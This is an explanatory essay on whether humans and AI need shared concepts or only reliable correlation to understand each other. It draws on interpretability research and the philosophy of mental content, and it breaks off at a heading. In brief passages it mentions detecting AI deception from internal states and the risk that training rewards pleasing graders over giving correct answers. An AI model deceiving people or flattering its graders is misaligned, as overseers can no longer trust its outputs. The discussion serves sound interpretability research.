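# Must humans and AI share concepts to understand each other, or is reliable correlation enough?

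## What it means for humans and AI to understand each other

People understand one another partly because they sort the world in similar ways. When two people call a film review hostile, they usually mean the same thing, and each can guess how the other would classify the next review. Artificial intelligence systems now read and write such reviews too, but they learn to do so through a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system predicts text well. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers stand for. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people and these systems need the same concepts to understand each other, or whether it is enough that what happens inside the system reliably correlates with the things people care about.

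### The sentiment unit

One experiment makes the disagreement concrete. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) that they had trained at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read each review one character at a time and updated 4,096 internal numbers, called units, as it went. It was trained only to predict the next character and was given no labels showing which reviews were favourable. Yet one unit tracked sentiment, the reviewer's attitude to the product. On IMDB film reviews, a simple cut-off on that unit separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

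The unit also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held it at its positive extreme, the model produced praise. At the negative extreme, it produced mostly complaints, with some cheerful sentences mixed in, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews more than five to one in the training data. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, says that predicting the next character "resulted in discovering the concept of sentiment".

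A more cautious description of the result is that the model contained a number that rose and fell with sentiment, at least in reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest later re-ran the analysis in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* and found some support for this description. When they removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs, accuracy on a set of short film-review sentences barely changed (91.76% with the unit, 91.87% without). A hundred units picked at random usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell to 52.17%, close to guessing. A person who read a harsh review ending in "Wonderful" might suspect sarcasm, but would not conclude that the reviewer loved the film.

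These findings are less damaging than they look. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input but didn't change the language model, so the deletion shows that information about sentiment is spread across many places and doesn't affect the steering result. Accuracy also collapsed largely because the classifier used only the model's state after the last character. When they averaged the states over the whole sentence, accuracy stayed at about 89% even with the extra word.

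Whether a model has a concept or only a correlate of it mostly affects what people can justifiably expect in new cases. A model that has the concept of sentiment should cope with letters, speeches and irony, but if it has only a correlate, people have no grounds to expect it to work on kinds of text that nobody has checked. OpenAI conceded at the time that the model struggled more the less a text resembled a review. Researchers call such a change from the cases they tested to the cases people encounter in use a distribution shift. Little is at stake with product reviews. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread hope that researchers can detect deception by AI systems from their internal states, and there it could matter a great deal whether a state represents deception or merely accompanied it in the test cases.

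### Concept, content and conception

A concept is a reusable way of sorting things, and a thinker can combine it with other concepts to think and reason. Someone with the concept of a hostile review can wonder whether a hostile review was fair, or imagine one of an unwritten book. The 2017 experiments did not test whether the sentiment unit could be combined in this way.

The content of a concept is what it refers to or is about. A conception is the set of beliefs and examples that a thinker associates with the concept. A Leibniz scholar and a student who knows only that Leibniz was a German philosopher have very different conceptions of him, but their concepts have the same content because both are about the same man. The student can therefore follow when the scholar talks about Leibniz. Here, two thinkers share a concept when their concepts have the same content. Some writers require more,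 such as similar conceptions or a readiness to draw the same inferences.

A language model's conception of sentiment would be peculiar, because the model would have formed it from text without ever having bought anything. On the definition just given, that does not settle whether the model shares our concept, any more than the student's ignorance does. The answer depends on what the unit represents, which is hard to determine. Williams and colleagues raise the general problem by asking what makes something a representation of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things. In Amazon reviews, a favourable attitude, a high star rating and a recent run of praising words nearly always occur together, so the unit could represent any of them and score much the same.

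Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think it is safest to call the unit's concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from ours. They assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, so their view of the unit is not independent evidence that its concept differs from ours. The separate name still seems a sensible precaution against labelling the unit with a human concept because we hope it fits.

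### Representations and how researchers look for them

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that tracks something and that the system uses because it tracks that thing. In an old thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends with the temperature, and its bending switches on the heating. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets three conditions for a representation in a language model. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In her example of misrepresentation, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb.

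Researchers look for information in a model by training a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from the model's activations (the values its units take on a given input). For example, according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), activations encode information about cats if a classifier can tell from them alone whether the input has to do with cats.

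Harding makes this exact. Let Z be the property, say sentiment, and h the activations. The mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about a text's sentiment before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, a measure of how far its predictions miss, cannot fall below H(Z | h). So the activations remove at least as much uncertainty as the gap between H(Z) and the probe's expected loss, which researchers estimate on fresh examples. A low loss alone proves little. If nearly all the texts are favourable, H(Z) is small from the start, and a probe that gives every text the same high odds of being favourable will have a low loss whatever the activations contain. A probe whose loss falls well below H(Z) establishes a reliable correlation, a dependable statistical match between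 a machine's state or output and a human category, over a stated range of cases. The range is part of the claim, because Harding defines the information relative to the inputs that make up a particular task.

A probe alone cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal state to see how its output changes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, but the probe might have worked this out from information that the model did not use. Researchers therefore edited the activations, and the model's output changed as it should have if the model was using them to keep track of the board.

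Overwriting the sentiment unit in 2017 was also an intervention, and later work has run similar experiments on larger models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) locates sentiment along a direction in the activations, a weighted combination of many units. Flipping the activations' component along that direction in a single layer reversed the model's sentiment classification of a film-review sentence 53.5% of the time. That is a large effect for such a small change, though nearly half the classifications did not change.

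Researchers now look for directions more often than for single units because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, one unit often carries information about several concepts. A common tool for separating these concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people then try to label. For example, a researcher might label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" if it is active mainly on mentions of the bridge. The label is a hypothesis in human words about what the feature stands for. Williams and colleagues note that the features also come out finer or coarser depending on the experimenter's settings, and that researchers lack a principled way to choose between them.

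The evidence that models have representations in the philosophers' sense is much better than it was in 2017. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion and averaged its activations over those stories. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. The main axis along which the directions differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, over the 45 emotions for which they had ratings.

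The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into a score for each activity, similar to a chess rating. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the states carry information about emotion, and the model uses them. It is less clear whether their content is the same as that of our emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that what they found "may work quite differently from human emotions". The directions followed whichever emotion was relevant to the words being processed, and the team did not find a lasting mood in any one character.

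### Predicting, explaining and communicating

Understanding a machine can mean at least three things: predicting what it will do, explaining why it did what it did, or exchanging messages with it that mean the same thing to both sides. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these a writer has in mind.

A correlation can let us predict something without explaining it. Suppose the 2017 model had contained a second unit whose value always matched that of the sentiment unit but which had no effect on anything downstream. We could predict the tone of the model's next sentence equally well from either unit, but the second unit wouldn't explain the tone because it did nothing to produce it. An explanation has to trace the causes. Williams and colleagues similarly say that mechanistic explanations show how regularities arise from causal structure rather than merely describing them. An explanation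 is faithful if it reports what actually produced an output, rather than only offering a plausible reason.

She would not have communicated with the model either. Suppose that the sentiment unit really represents star ratings. Her forecasts would almost always be right for Amazon reviews. But if she took a high value to mean "this writer is pleased", she would be misinterpreting it. The error would show only when a writer's rating did not match their feelings, as when someone gives five stars out of pity. Cases like this give some support to the view, common among philosophers, that communication requires shared concepts.

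Communication and explanation are also possible without each other. Two friends can talk all evening without knowing anything about how each other's brains produce sentences, and a neurologist can explain why a patient's speech is slurred without understanding any of the words.

### Two directions

Understanding between people and machines also has two directions, and success in one does not bring success in the other. A person may want to know what a model's states and outputs mean, and a model may have to infer what a person means by "polite", "urgent" or "safe". Hewitt and colleagues treat both as one communication problem, in which people must grasp machine concepts and convey their own.

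Humans and AI have very different means of understanding each other. Researchers can open a model up, read every activation and change any of them, but they have no everyday experience of what those activations stand for. A language model has an enormous record of human writing but no access to anyone's brain. A model may write a convincing sad story on request while nobody can say which of its internal states made the story sad. In the 2017 case, by contrast, researchers obtained favourable reviews by overwriting a number, so the model never had to interpret a request. They controlled its output and had some insight into the model, but it understood nothing about them. Mutual intelligibility requires each party to understand the other well enough for the purpose at hand.

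### Three views

On the shared-concept view, people and machines understand each other only if they have concepts with the same content. On the correlation view, the machine's internal states and outputs need only vary reliably with what people care about, across the cases in which people rely on them. On the bridging view, human and machine concepts may well differ, but people and machines can close the gap by learning each other's concepts or coining new words for them. The hardest cases are alien concepts, which a machine uses but for which humans currently have no equivalent. Humans may or may not be able to acquire them.

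Both views can accept that correlation is enough for a company that only wants to sort reviews. They disagree about what happens when conditions change. Probes that work well on one kind of text sometimes fail on another. A defender of shared concepts will say that a machine with the real concept would have classified the new text correctly. A defender of correlation can reply that people who have the concept of sentiment also misread reviews, and that testing on more kinds of text helps more than a theory of content.

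## The view that understanding requires shared concepts

### The argument from communication

The case for shared concepts starts with conversation between people. Suppose Ana says "I left it by the bank", meaning the river bank, and Ben looks for it outside the bank where she keeps her money. Ben heard every word but didn't understand her, because he attached a different concept to "bank". Many philosophers generalise from cases like this to the view that people understand one another when they attach the same concepts to the same words, so concepts must be things more than one person can have.

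Philosophers call this requirement publicity. Jerry Fodor made it one of his conditions on any theory of concepts, as Stainton and Viger (2000) recount in a review of his book on the subject. Jesse Prinz accepts it too, although he disagrees with Fodor about what concepts are. In *The Publicity of Thought*, Onofri (2017) states it as a principle about thoughts: if two people communicate successfully, they can have the same thought.

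*The Myth of Concept Publicity* (Duhau Girola, 2012) sets out a second argument for publicity before rejecting the principle. Many people go to a sandwich shop because they are hungry and believe it sells sandwiches. One explanation covers them all only if they share the concepts in it. The same applies when someone says that a model refused a request because it judged the request dangerous. We use this kind of explanation for people, and applying it to a model is only as good as the match between the model's concept of danger and ours.

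It is harder to say how much two thinkers must share. Sharing the same content is sometimes not enough. In an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, two people are watching a man on television and don't realise he is also the man they see on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other takes her to mean the man on the train. Both are thinking of the same man, but the second has misunderstood the first.

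One remedy is to count two concepts as different whenever a rational person could fail to notice that they refer to the same thing. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, so by this test he had two concepts of her. But a test that draws such fine distinctions may imply that hardly any two people share a concept. Onofri points out that if two thoughts are the same only when they support exactly the same inferences, then two people can both think that Venus is bright only if all their beliefs about the heavens match.

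Duhau Girola concludes that concepts are not public in the strict sense of being identical across people. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, argues that even Fodor's theory makes concepts impossible to share. Onofri tries to save the claim that concepts are public by identifying thoughts through their relations to one another, but *Shareability of thought and Frege's constraint* (2024) argues that his version fails and needs repair. A modest version of the argument survives this dispute. It holds that speaker and hearer must be thinking about the same thing, and that the hearer must be able to tell that they are.

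In *Are Concepts Public?*, Lalumera (2005) suggests that communication produces shared concepts more than it presupposes them. People often pick up a concept by hearing others use the word for it. If that is right, a machine might come to share human concepts by taking part in human language.

### How a chatbot could share the concept of a headache

In 2021, one philosopher worked out in detail what an AI would need in order to share concepts with humans. His example was a future medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. To understand "I have a headache", the chatbot would need a concept that refers to headaches, although it has no head and receives only text. He argued that such a chatbot could have this concept, but that OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, could not.

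His argument begins with what a system is for. A representation's function is to carry information, and it can be accurate or inaccurate because it can perform that function well or badly. The information a system needs depends on what the whole system is supposed to do. The medical chatbot is supposed to reach correct diagnoses, so it needs information about rashes, headaches and skin. If it wrongly registers a rash, its advice is likely to be wrong, and the error in the representation explains the bad advice. So its internal states can be about rashes, not just the word "rash".

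A system can represent rashes without having the concept of a rash, because a concept must combine freely with other concepts. Gareth Evans called this requirement the generality constraint. For example, an animal that can think "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" has these concepts only if it can also think "my skin is green" and "this plant is red". Elisabeth Camp's more demanding version requires that the thinker be able to form the new combinations without anything present to prompt them. A good medical chatbot would plausibly meet both versions, because it would have to represent swelling in an ankle or an abdomen, and consider whether a patient has shingles before the patient has said anything to confirm it.

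The remaining question is whether the chatbot would share our concept of pain even though it has never felt pain. The argument relies on social externalism, the view that the content of a person's concept depends partly on what the associated word means in their community. Tyler Burge's standard example is a patient who suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis. He has the same concept as his doctor because he uses the doctor's word and would accept correction.

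A chatbot could defer in the same way. If it applied "tattoo" to a mark from a felt-tip pen and a user corrected it, it would change how it used the word. It could also use people as a kind of instrument, activating one internal symbol whenever a user reports a headache. That symbol would correlate fairly reliably with headaches, and on some theories that is enough to make the symbol about headaches.

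Some philosophers would object that nobody can have the concept of pain without having felt pain. They may be right, but it would be strange to say that Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, did not understand the word "red". The chatbot would be an odd case of the same kind, with excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but no experience of them. Its conception of headaches would differ greatly from a patient's, but its concept could still have the same content.

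On this argument, GPT-3 failed at the first step because it was trained only to predict the next word, which required information only about words. It answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without being given useful context. But a model could do that by registering that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing anything about kings, and such a model would also repeat popular mistakes. Using GPT-3 for other jobs afterwards would not change this, because on this theory only the purposes that shaped a system can give its states content.

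### Whether the verdict on GPT-3 still holds

The verdict doesn't apply to current models. Developers now train language models to complete tasks as well as to predict text. For instance, a model writes a program, and training strengthens whatever made the program pass its tests. These purposes count by the argument's own standard, because they guided how the system was modified. Many models also take images as input, so the worry about text-only systems applies less to them.

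It is less clear what the new purposes make the models' states *about*. Training a model on whether programs pass tests gives it a function that concerns programs, which does little to explain what its states associated with "headache" are about. A model trained to answer medical questions is a closer case, but if the training rewards answers that human graders like, its function could be to help patients or to satisfy graders. These functions require different information whenever a grader can't tell a good answer from a plausible one. The theory needs a principled way to choose between them, and the developers' stated intentions may not match what the training rewarded.

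The verdict may have been premature even for GPT-3. It rests on the assumption that a system that predicts text needs to represent only text. But Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves, learned to keep track of the board. Othello is a special case, since the moves completely determine the board. Still, the example shows that we have to examine a system's internals, not just its task, to find out what it represents.

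### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that looking inside an AI system is the wrong way to find out what its outputs mean. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the system's ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question.

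Cappelen and Dever say that looking inside a machine is the wrong way to find out what it means, because content also depends on outside causes and uses. The same is true of people. Looking inside someone's skull doesn't reveal what they mean by "Paris", just as examining a banknote's threads under a microscope doesn't reveal why it is valuable, because its value comes from what people do with it.

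Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, someone first attaches a name to a thing, for example by naming a baby. Other people pick up the name, intending to use it for the same person, and pass it on. A later speaker can therefore refer to Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. SmartCredit has never named anything and has no intentions, so Cappelen and Dever use its training to explain what its outputs refer to. Programmers labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and the training process adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels. They propose that this history anchors the output to the property of being high risk, so SmartCredit can say that Lucie is high risk and mean what the bank means.

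The details matter more than one might expect. Suppose that Lucie really is high risk and the system gives this a probability p. The training process needs a rule for penalising errors, and two common rules are

Brier penalty = (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))²

log-loss penalty = −log₁₀ p

If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises from 1.960 to 1.996, less than 2%, while the log-loss penalty rises from 2 to 3, or 50%. Log-loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Suppose SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. The property that best fits its outputs might then be "high risk" or "a bitcoin speculator or high risk", depending on the scoring rule.

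Cappelen and Dever would choose between these interpretations by asking which gives the system's *users* more knowledge. The answer depends on factors like how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them. So two banks could run identical copies of SmartCredit, and the same output could mean different things at each. This is strange if we assign content to understand the machine, but less so if we do it to understand what the bank is telling its customers.

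### Sharing that does not help with prediction

On these theories a machine can share our concepts quite easily, perhaps too easily for the sharing to be of much use. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with another imaginary system, a network that has learned from labelled photographs to blink when it sees a stop sign. Its training guarantees only that it reacts to some property, which they call S, that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S could be a pattern of pixels too complicated for any human to grasp. A few pieces of coloured tape, or changes to the image too small for a person to see, can remove S from a stop sign or add it to something else.

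They use this case to argue against treating AI outputs as mere evidence with no content. But it is an equal problem for their own theory. By the standard they apply to SmartCredit, the network's blink means "stop sign" because of the labels in its training, even though S is what makes it blink. A passenger in a driverless car who learns that the network shares her concept of a stop sign has therefore learned nothing about whether it will notice a stop sign with tape on it.

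Content determines what counts as a mistake. If the network's output were about S, it would be right to ignore the taped sign. A patient with odd beliefs about arthritis shares the doctor's concept, but the doctor can't predict him on that basis, so the problem isn't limited to machines. But the doctor can usually rely on many other beliefs they share, and can ask the patient what he thinks.

Someone who wants to predict a machine therefore needs more than shared content. They also need to know something about its conception, the inferences it draws, or the states that produce its output. Cappelen and Dever admit a related limit in their account, which explains at most how SmartCredit can say that Lucie is high risk and falls far short of explaining why she is.

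### Building human concepts into the machine

Engineers have tried to get the more demanding kind of sharing by testing for human concepts inside a network or by forcing the network to use them. The best-known test is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which a team led from Google introduced in 2018. To ask whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it recognises zebras, researchers collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. They train a probe at one layer to tell the two sets apart, which yields a direction, v, that points towards the striped examples. They then take zebra photographs and measure how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v:

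sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

Here h stands for the activations, and f is the function that computes the zebra score from them. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. Researchers repeat the procedure with different random photographs to check that a meaningless direction would not score as well.

Unlike a probe alone, TCAV tests whether the information affects the output. But its results depend on the choice of examples. If most of the striped photographs also have high contrast, v may point towards high contrast. The person who chose the photographs calls the direction "stripes", and she cannot tell from the score whether that label is wrong.

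Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, are built to use human concepts and work in two stages. The first stage takes an image, say a knee X-ray, and estimates a list of features that doctors have chosen and labelled, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second predicts how severe the arthritis is from that list alone. The model and the doctor therefore seem to share concepts by design. A doctor can read the list, and if the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct the entry and get a new prediction.

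Later work found that the bottleneck leaks information beyond the listed concepts. This can happen because the first stage usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, not just a yes or no. If the model gives "bone spurs" a value of 0.81 for one patient and 0.84 for another, a doctor would read both as "probably yes". But the small difference might carry other information about the X-ray that helps the second stage predict severity. When the doctor changes the value to 1, she corrects the model about bone spurs but may also erase that extra information. Allowing only 0 or 1 reduces the leakage but usually lowers accuracy.

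The unit for bone spurs would easily pass Cappelen and Dever's test, because it was trained to match doctors' labels for bone spurs. It also helps produce the output, which is more than their test requires. Even so, we can't safely assume that it represents only the doctor's concept. Its label gives what its makers trained it to indicate, and finding out what else it indicates takes further experiments.

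### Whether the outputs mean anything

All of this assumes that a language model's outputs have some meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that what words mean on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

The argument begins with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would judge her statement false, even though it is true on her listeners' interpretation. So her intention fixed what "bat" meant. The argument then extends to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to intend the conventions of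 one language rather than another. These intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

Language models, they say, lack even these implicit intentions. A model first breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket. It learns to predict tokens throughout its training, including fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data), so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

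This part of the argument is weaker than the part about Sita. A model starts with the same encoding for "bat" every time, but each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" soon differ between the cave and the cricket match. The account of training also fits GPT-3 better than it fits models trained on whether their programs work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves define an implicit intention as a connection from internal representations to behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion states that affect behaviour in this way, though these are far from an intention to mean an animal by "bat". They still suggest that the way a model processes tokens doesn't settle whether it has such intentions, and that the question is partly a matter for experiment.

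Hattiangadi and Schoubye can fall back on the more general claim that any set of numbers inside a model has infinitely many possible interpretations. But so does any pattern of firing in a brain. Something has to single out one interpretation in the human case. Externalists think it is partly a person's history and surroundings, and models have those too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's replies to externalists are better. They accept that the outside world helps to fix reference, but they point out that Kripke himself required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not referred to the emperor. A causal link isn't enough either, because most effects don't represent their causes. Elsewhere in their book, Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system can refer to the main source of the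 information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the problem of "Muhammad", a name that millions of men share. If most of the training text containing the name was about a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. An externalist could answer that the customer's own records, which the chatbot has just received, fix the reference instead. That seems right, but it means giving up the idea that training alone fixes reference.

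If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are correct, people and language models share no meanings, because only people have any, but the models' outputs can still be useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that makes sense as an answer, and learns something true. The reader is treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. They think this often brings knowledge, even though the reader and the model are not communicating.

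## The view that reliable correlation is enough

The reader who learned from a chatbot that bats can fly only needed its answers to be reliably true. Defenders of the correlation view think that much of what people want from AI requires only this kind of reliability. Some hold that a state's content consists in its correlations, so a machine whose states correlate with the right things already has part of what the shared-concept view demands. Others hold that people can predict a machine, or rely on it, without settling what its states are about.

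### Dretske on information

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain meaning in terms of natural regularities. For example, the number of rings in a tree trunk carries information about the tree's age, although nobody put them there for that purpose. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes this kind of correlation as the most popular starting point for explaining how a purely physical system can represent the world.

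In a book of 1981, Dretske defined information exactly. A signal r carries the information that some thing s has a property F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. The signal has to remove all doubt, and there must have been some doubt to remove. By this standard, the sentiment unit from 2017 never carried the information that a review was favourable, because it was wrong about 8% of the time. At most it carried the information that the review was probably favourable. Harding's measure, which counts any reduction in uncertainty, is much more lenient, and machine-learning researchers usually have something like hers in mind.

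The strict definition makes error hard to explain. If a signal carries the information that s is F only when s really is F, then no signal can carry false information, yet beliefs are often false. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit when nobody is at the door. If the ring means whatever it reliably varies with, it means only that current is flowing, not that someone is pressing the button, so even this ring is true. Loosening the definition doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that if both dogs and blows to the head cause a certain mental state, it is hard to show on a simple causal theory why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

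Dretske answered by bringing in functions. We say the faulty doorbell is wrong because its job is to signal that someone is pressing the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls theories of this kind teleological, and the argument about the medical chatbot used one. But we gave the doorbell its job, and Dretske wanted a function that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. He found a candidate in marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim down, away from surface oxygen that would poison them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets lead them up to the surface and they die. It seems natural to say that the magnets have misled them about where the safe water is.

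But one could also say that the magnets' function is to indicate magnetic north, in which case they worked perfectly. Dretske concluded from this problem that creatures as simple as bacteria may not misrepresent anything. He looked instead to animals that can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones. An animal might recognise a predator by its shape, smell or call, and learn to recognise it by its tracks. No fixed list of cues describes what its inner state responds to, because the animal can keep learning new cues, and the only thing they all have in common is the predator.

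This suggests a test for AI systems. A state that responds only to the word "wonderful" may well be about the word. If it also responds to understated praise, to praise in French, and to a new slang term the model has seen in a few examples, it most likely tracks praise. But a state that passes this test does much more than correlate with praise in one set of reviews. For Dretske, a state's content depends on function and learning as well as correlation, so his theory gives less support to the claim that correlation is enough than people sometimes suppose.

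### Prediction as the test of belief

Daniel Dennett doubted that there is any deep fact about an inner state's function. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters that also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In New York, accepting that coin is a mistake. If the owner ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for Panamanian coins, accepting the coin is correct and accepting a quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought human minds are no different, because natural selection gave our inner states their functions without settling exactly what those functions are.

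Dennett proposed a different way to decide whether something has beliefs. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and understands the position, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs. He thought that these patterns were real and not a convenient fiction, because someone who predicted every particle in a chess player's body but never noticed that she was trying to win would have missed something.

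If Dennett is right, we can understand a machine even if it doesn't resemble us inside. On his view, a person and a language model can both believe that Paris is in France if we can predict what each will do by attributing this belief to them.

The method depends on the skill of the person using it, though. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) retells a story from the computer scientist Donald Michie. In 1977, Ken Thompson presented a program that played one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook, by looking up its moves in a table that covered every possible position. Thompson invited International Masters to play the side with the queen, which should win. They failed because the program defended in ways that struck them as bizarre, such as moving its king and rook apart. They could have correctly assumed that it would play the best move,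 but this didn't help them because they couldn't work out what the best move was. When they wanted to know its strategy, the only answer available was that the move was in the table.

John Zerilli has applied Dennett's idea to machine learning. In 2019, he and three colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. We expect a judge to give reasons for a sentence, but we don't ask for a scan of her brain. Her reasons may be inaccurate, since psychologists have found that people often misreport why they made a decision. Zerilli and his colleagues concluded that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should also give reasons. On this view, the bank that refused Lucie a mortgage should tell her something like "the system classed you as high risk because you missed two payments". In a later paper, Zerilli argued that researchers are broadly right to make explanations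 easy to follow, even if this makes them less complete and less realistic.

An explanation of this kind can still be wrong by Dennett's own standard. If SmartCredit would have refused Lucie even without the missed payments, someone who believed the bank's explanation would wrongly predict that it would accept her if she paid on time. So under Zerilli's proposal the bank can't give just any plausible reason, though it doesn't have to describe the mechanism faithfully. The comparison with judges is also open to question, because if judges often give inaccurate reasons, that may be a good argument for checking judges more carefully rather than for accepting the same from machines.

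### Trusting a tested record

Many philosophers think that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. A child can know that there is a cup on the table without having a theory of vision. This view is called reliabilism, and in 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended it to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". They accepted that nobody can follow a large computation step by step. They argued that people can still have good grounds for trusting its results, and they named four:

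- checks that the program calculates what it should and that its results fit known cases
- tests of whether the results survive changes to the assumptions
- the history of similar programs, including their failures
- the judgement of experts in the subject

Assessing a simulation's reliability involves more than counting its past successes. An expert who judges that a simulation leaves out something important, for instance, uses her understanding of the subject, though not of every step in the computation.

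Durán later made the same case for medical AI with Karin Jongsma. They argued that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a reliable system even if nobody can see how it works, but that this alone doesn't justify acting on it. A doctor might be right to believe a system's forecast that an operation would add a year to a patient's life, but she would still have to find out whether the patient wants the operation.

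The ethicist Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The justification for prescribing both drugs is evidence that they help. London also thought that medical theories about mechanisms are often wrong, so a hospital that insists on an explanation may choose a worse treatment because its explanation is more convincing.

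A case from cardiology fits his argument. Cardiologists used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. In a large trial in the late 1980s, the drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not. The theory had been sensible, and only a trial that counted deaths could show that it was wrong. But the case is also a problem for the view that correlation is enough, because irregular heartbeats did correlate with death.

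Maya Krishnan argued at about the same time that the demand for interpretable AI is confused. She said people use "interpretable" without a clear meaning and usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or fair treatment. She thought we should pursue those goals directly. Suppose a hospital worries that a skin-cancer classifier misses more cancers on dark skin. It can compare how often the classifier misses cancers on dark and on light skin without knowing what any unit in the network represents. If the rates differ, knowing more about the network might help fix the problem, but so might other remedies, such as collecting more photographs of dark skin.

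Srinvasan and colleagues accept that explanations are sometimes unnecessary. They give the example of ARDA, a Google tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developers trained it on labels from more than a hundred clinicians and tested it in a clinical trial, and it helps sort patients in places where one clinician may see thousands a day. But they write that when an expert and a machine work together on a problem neither can solve alone, the two seem to need at least some shared understanding of the field's concepts. This division seems right to me, though the boundary will often be unclear in practice.

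The main objection to relying on a track record is that it covers only tested cases. A tool that does well in one hospital may do badly in another with different scanners or patients.

### Judging interpretability by its uses
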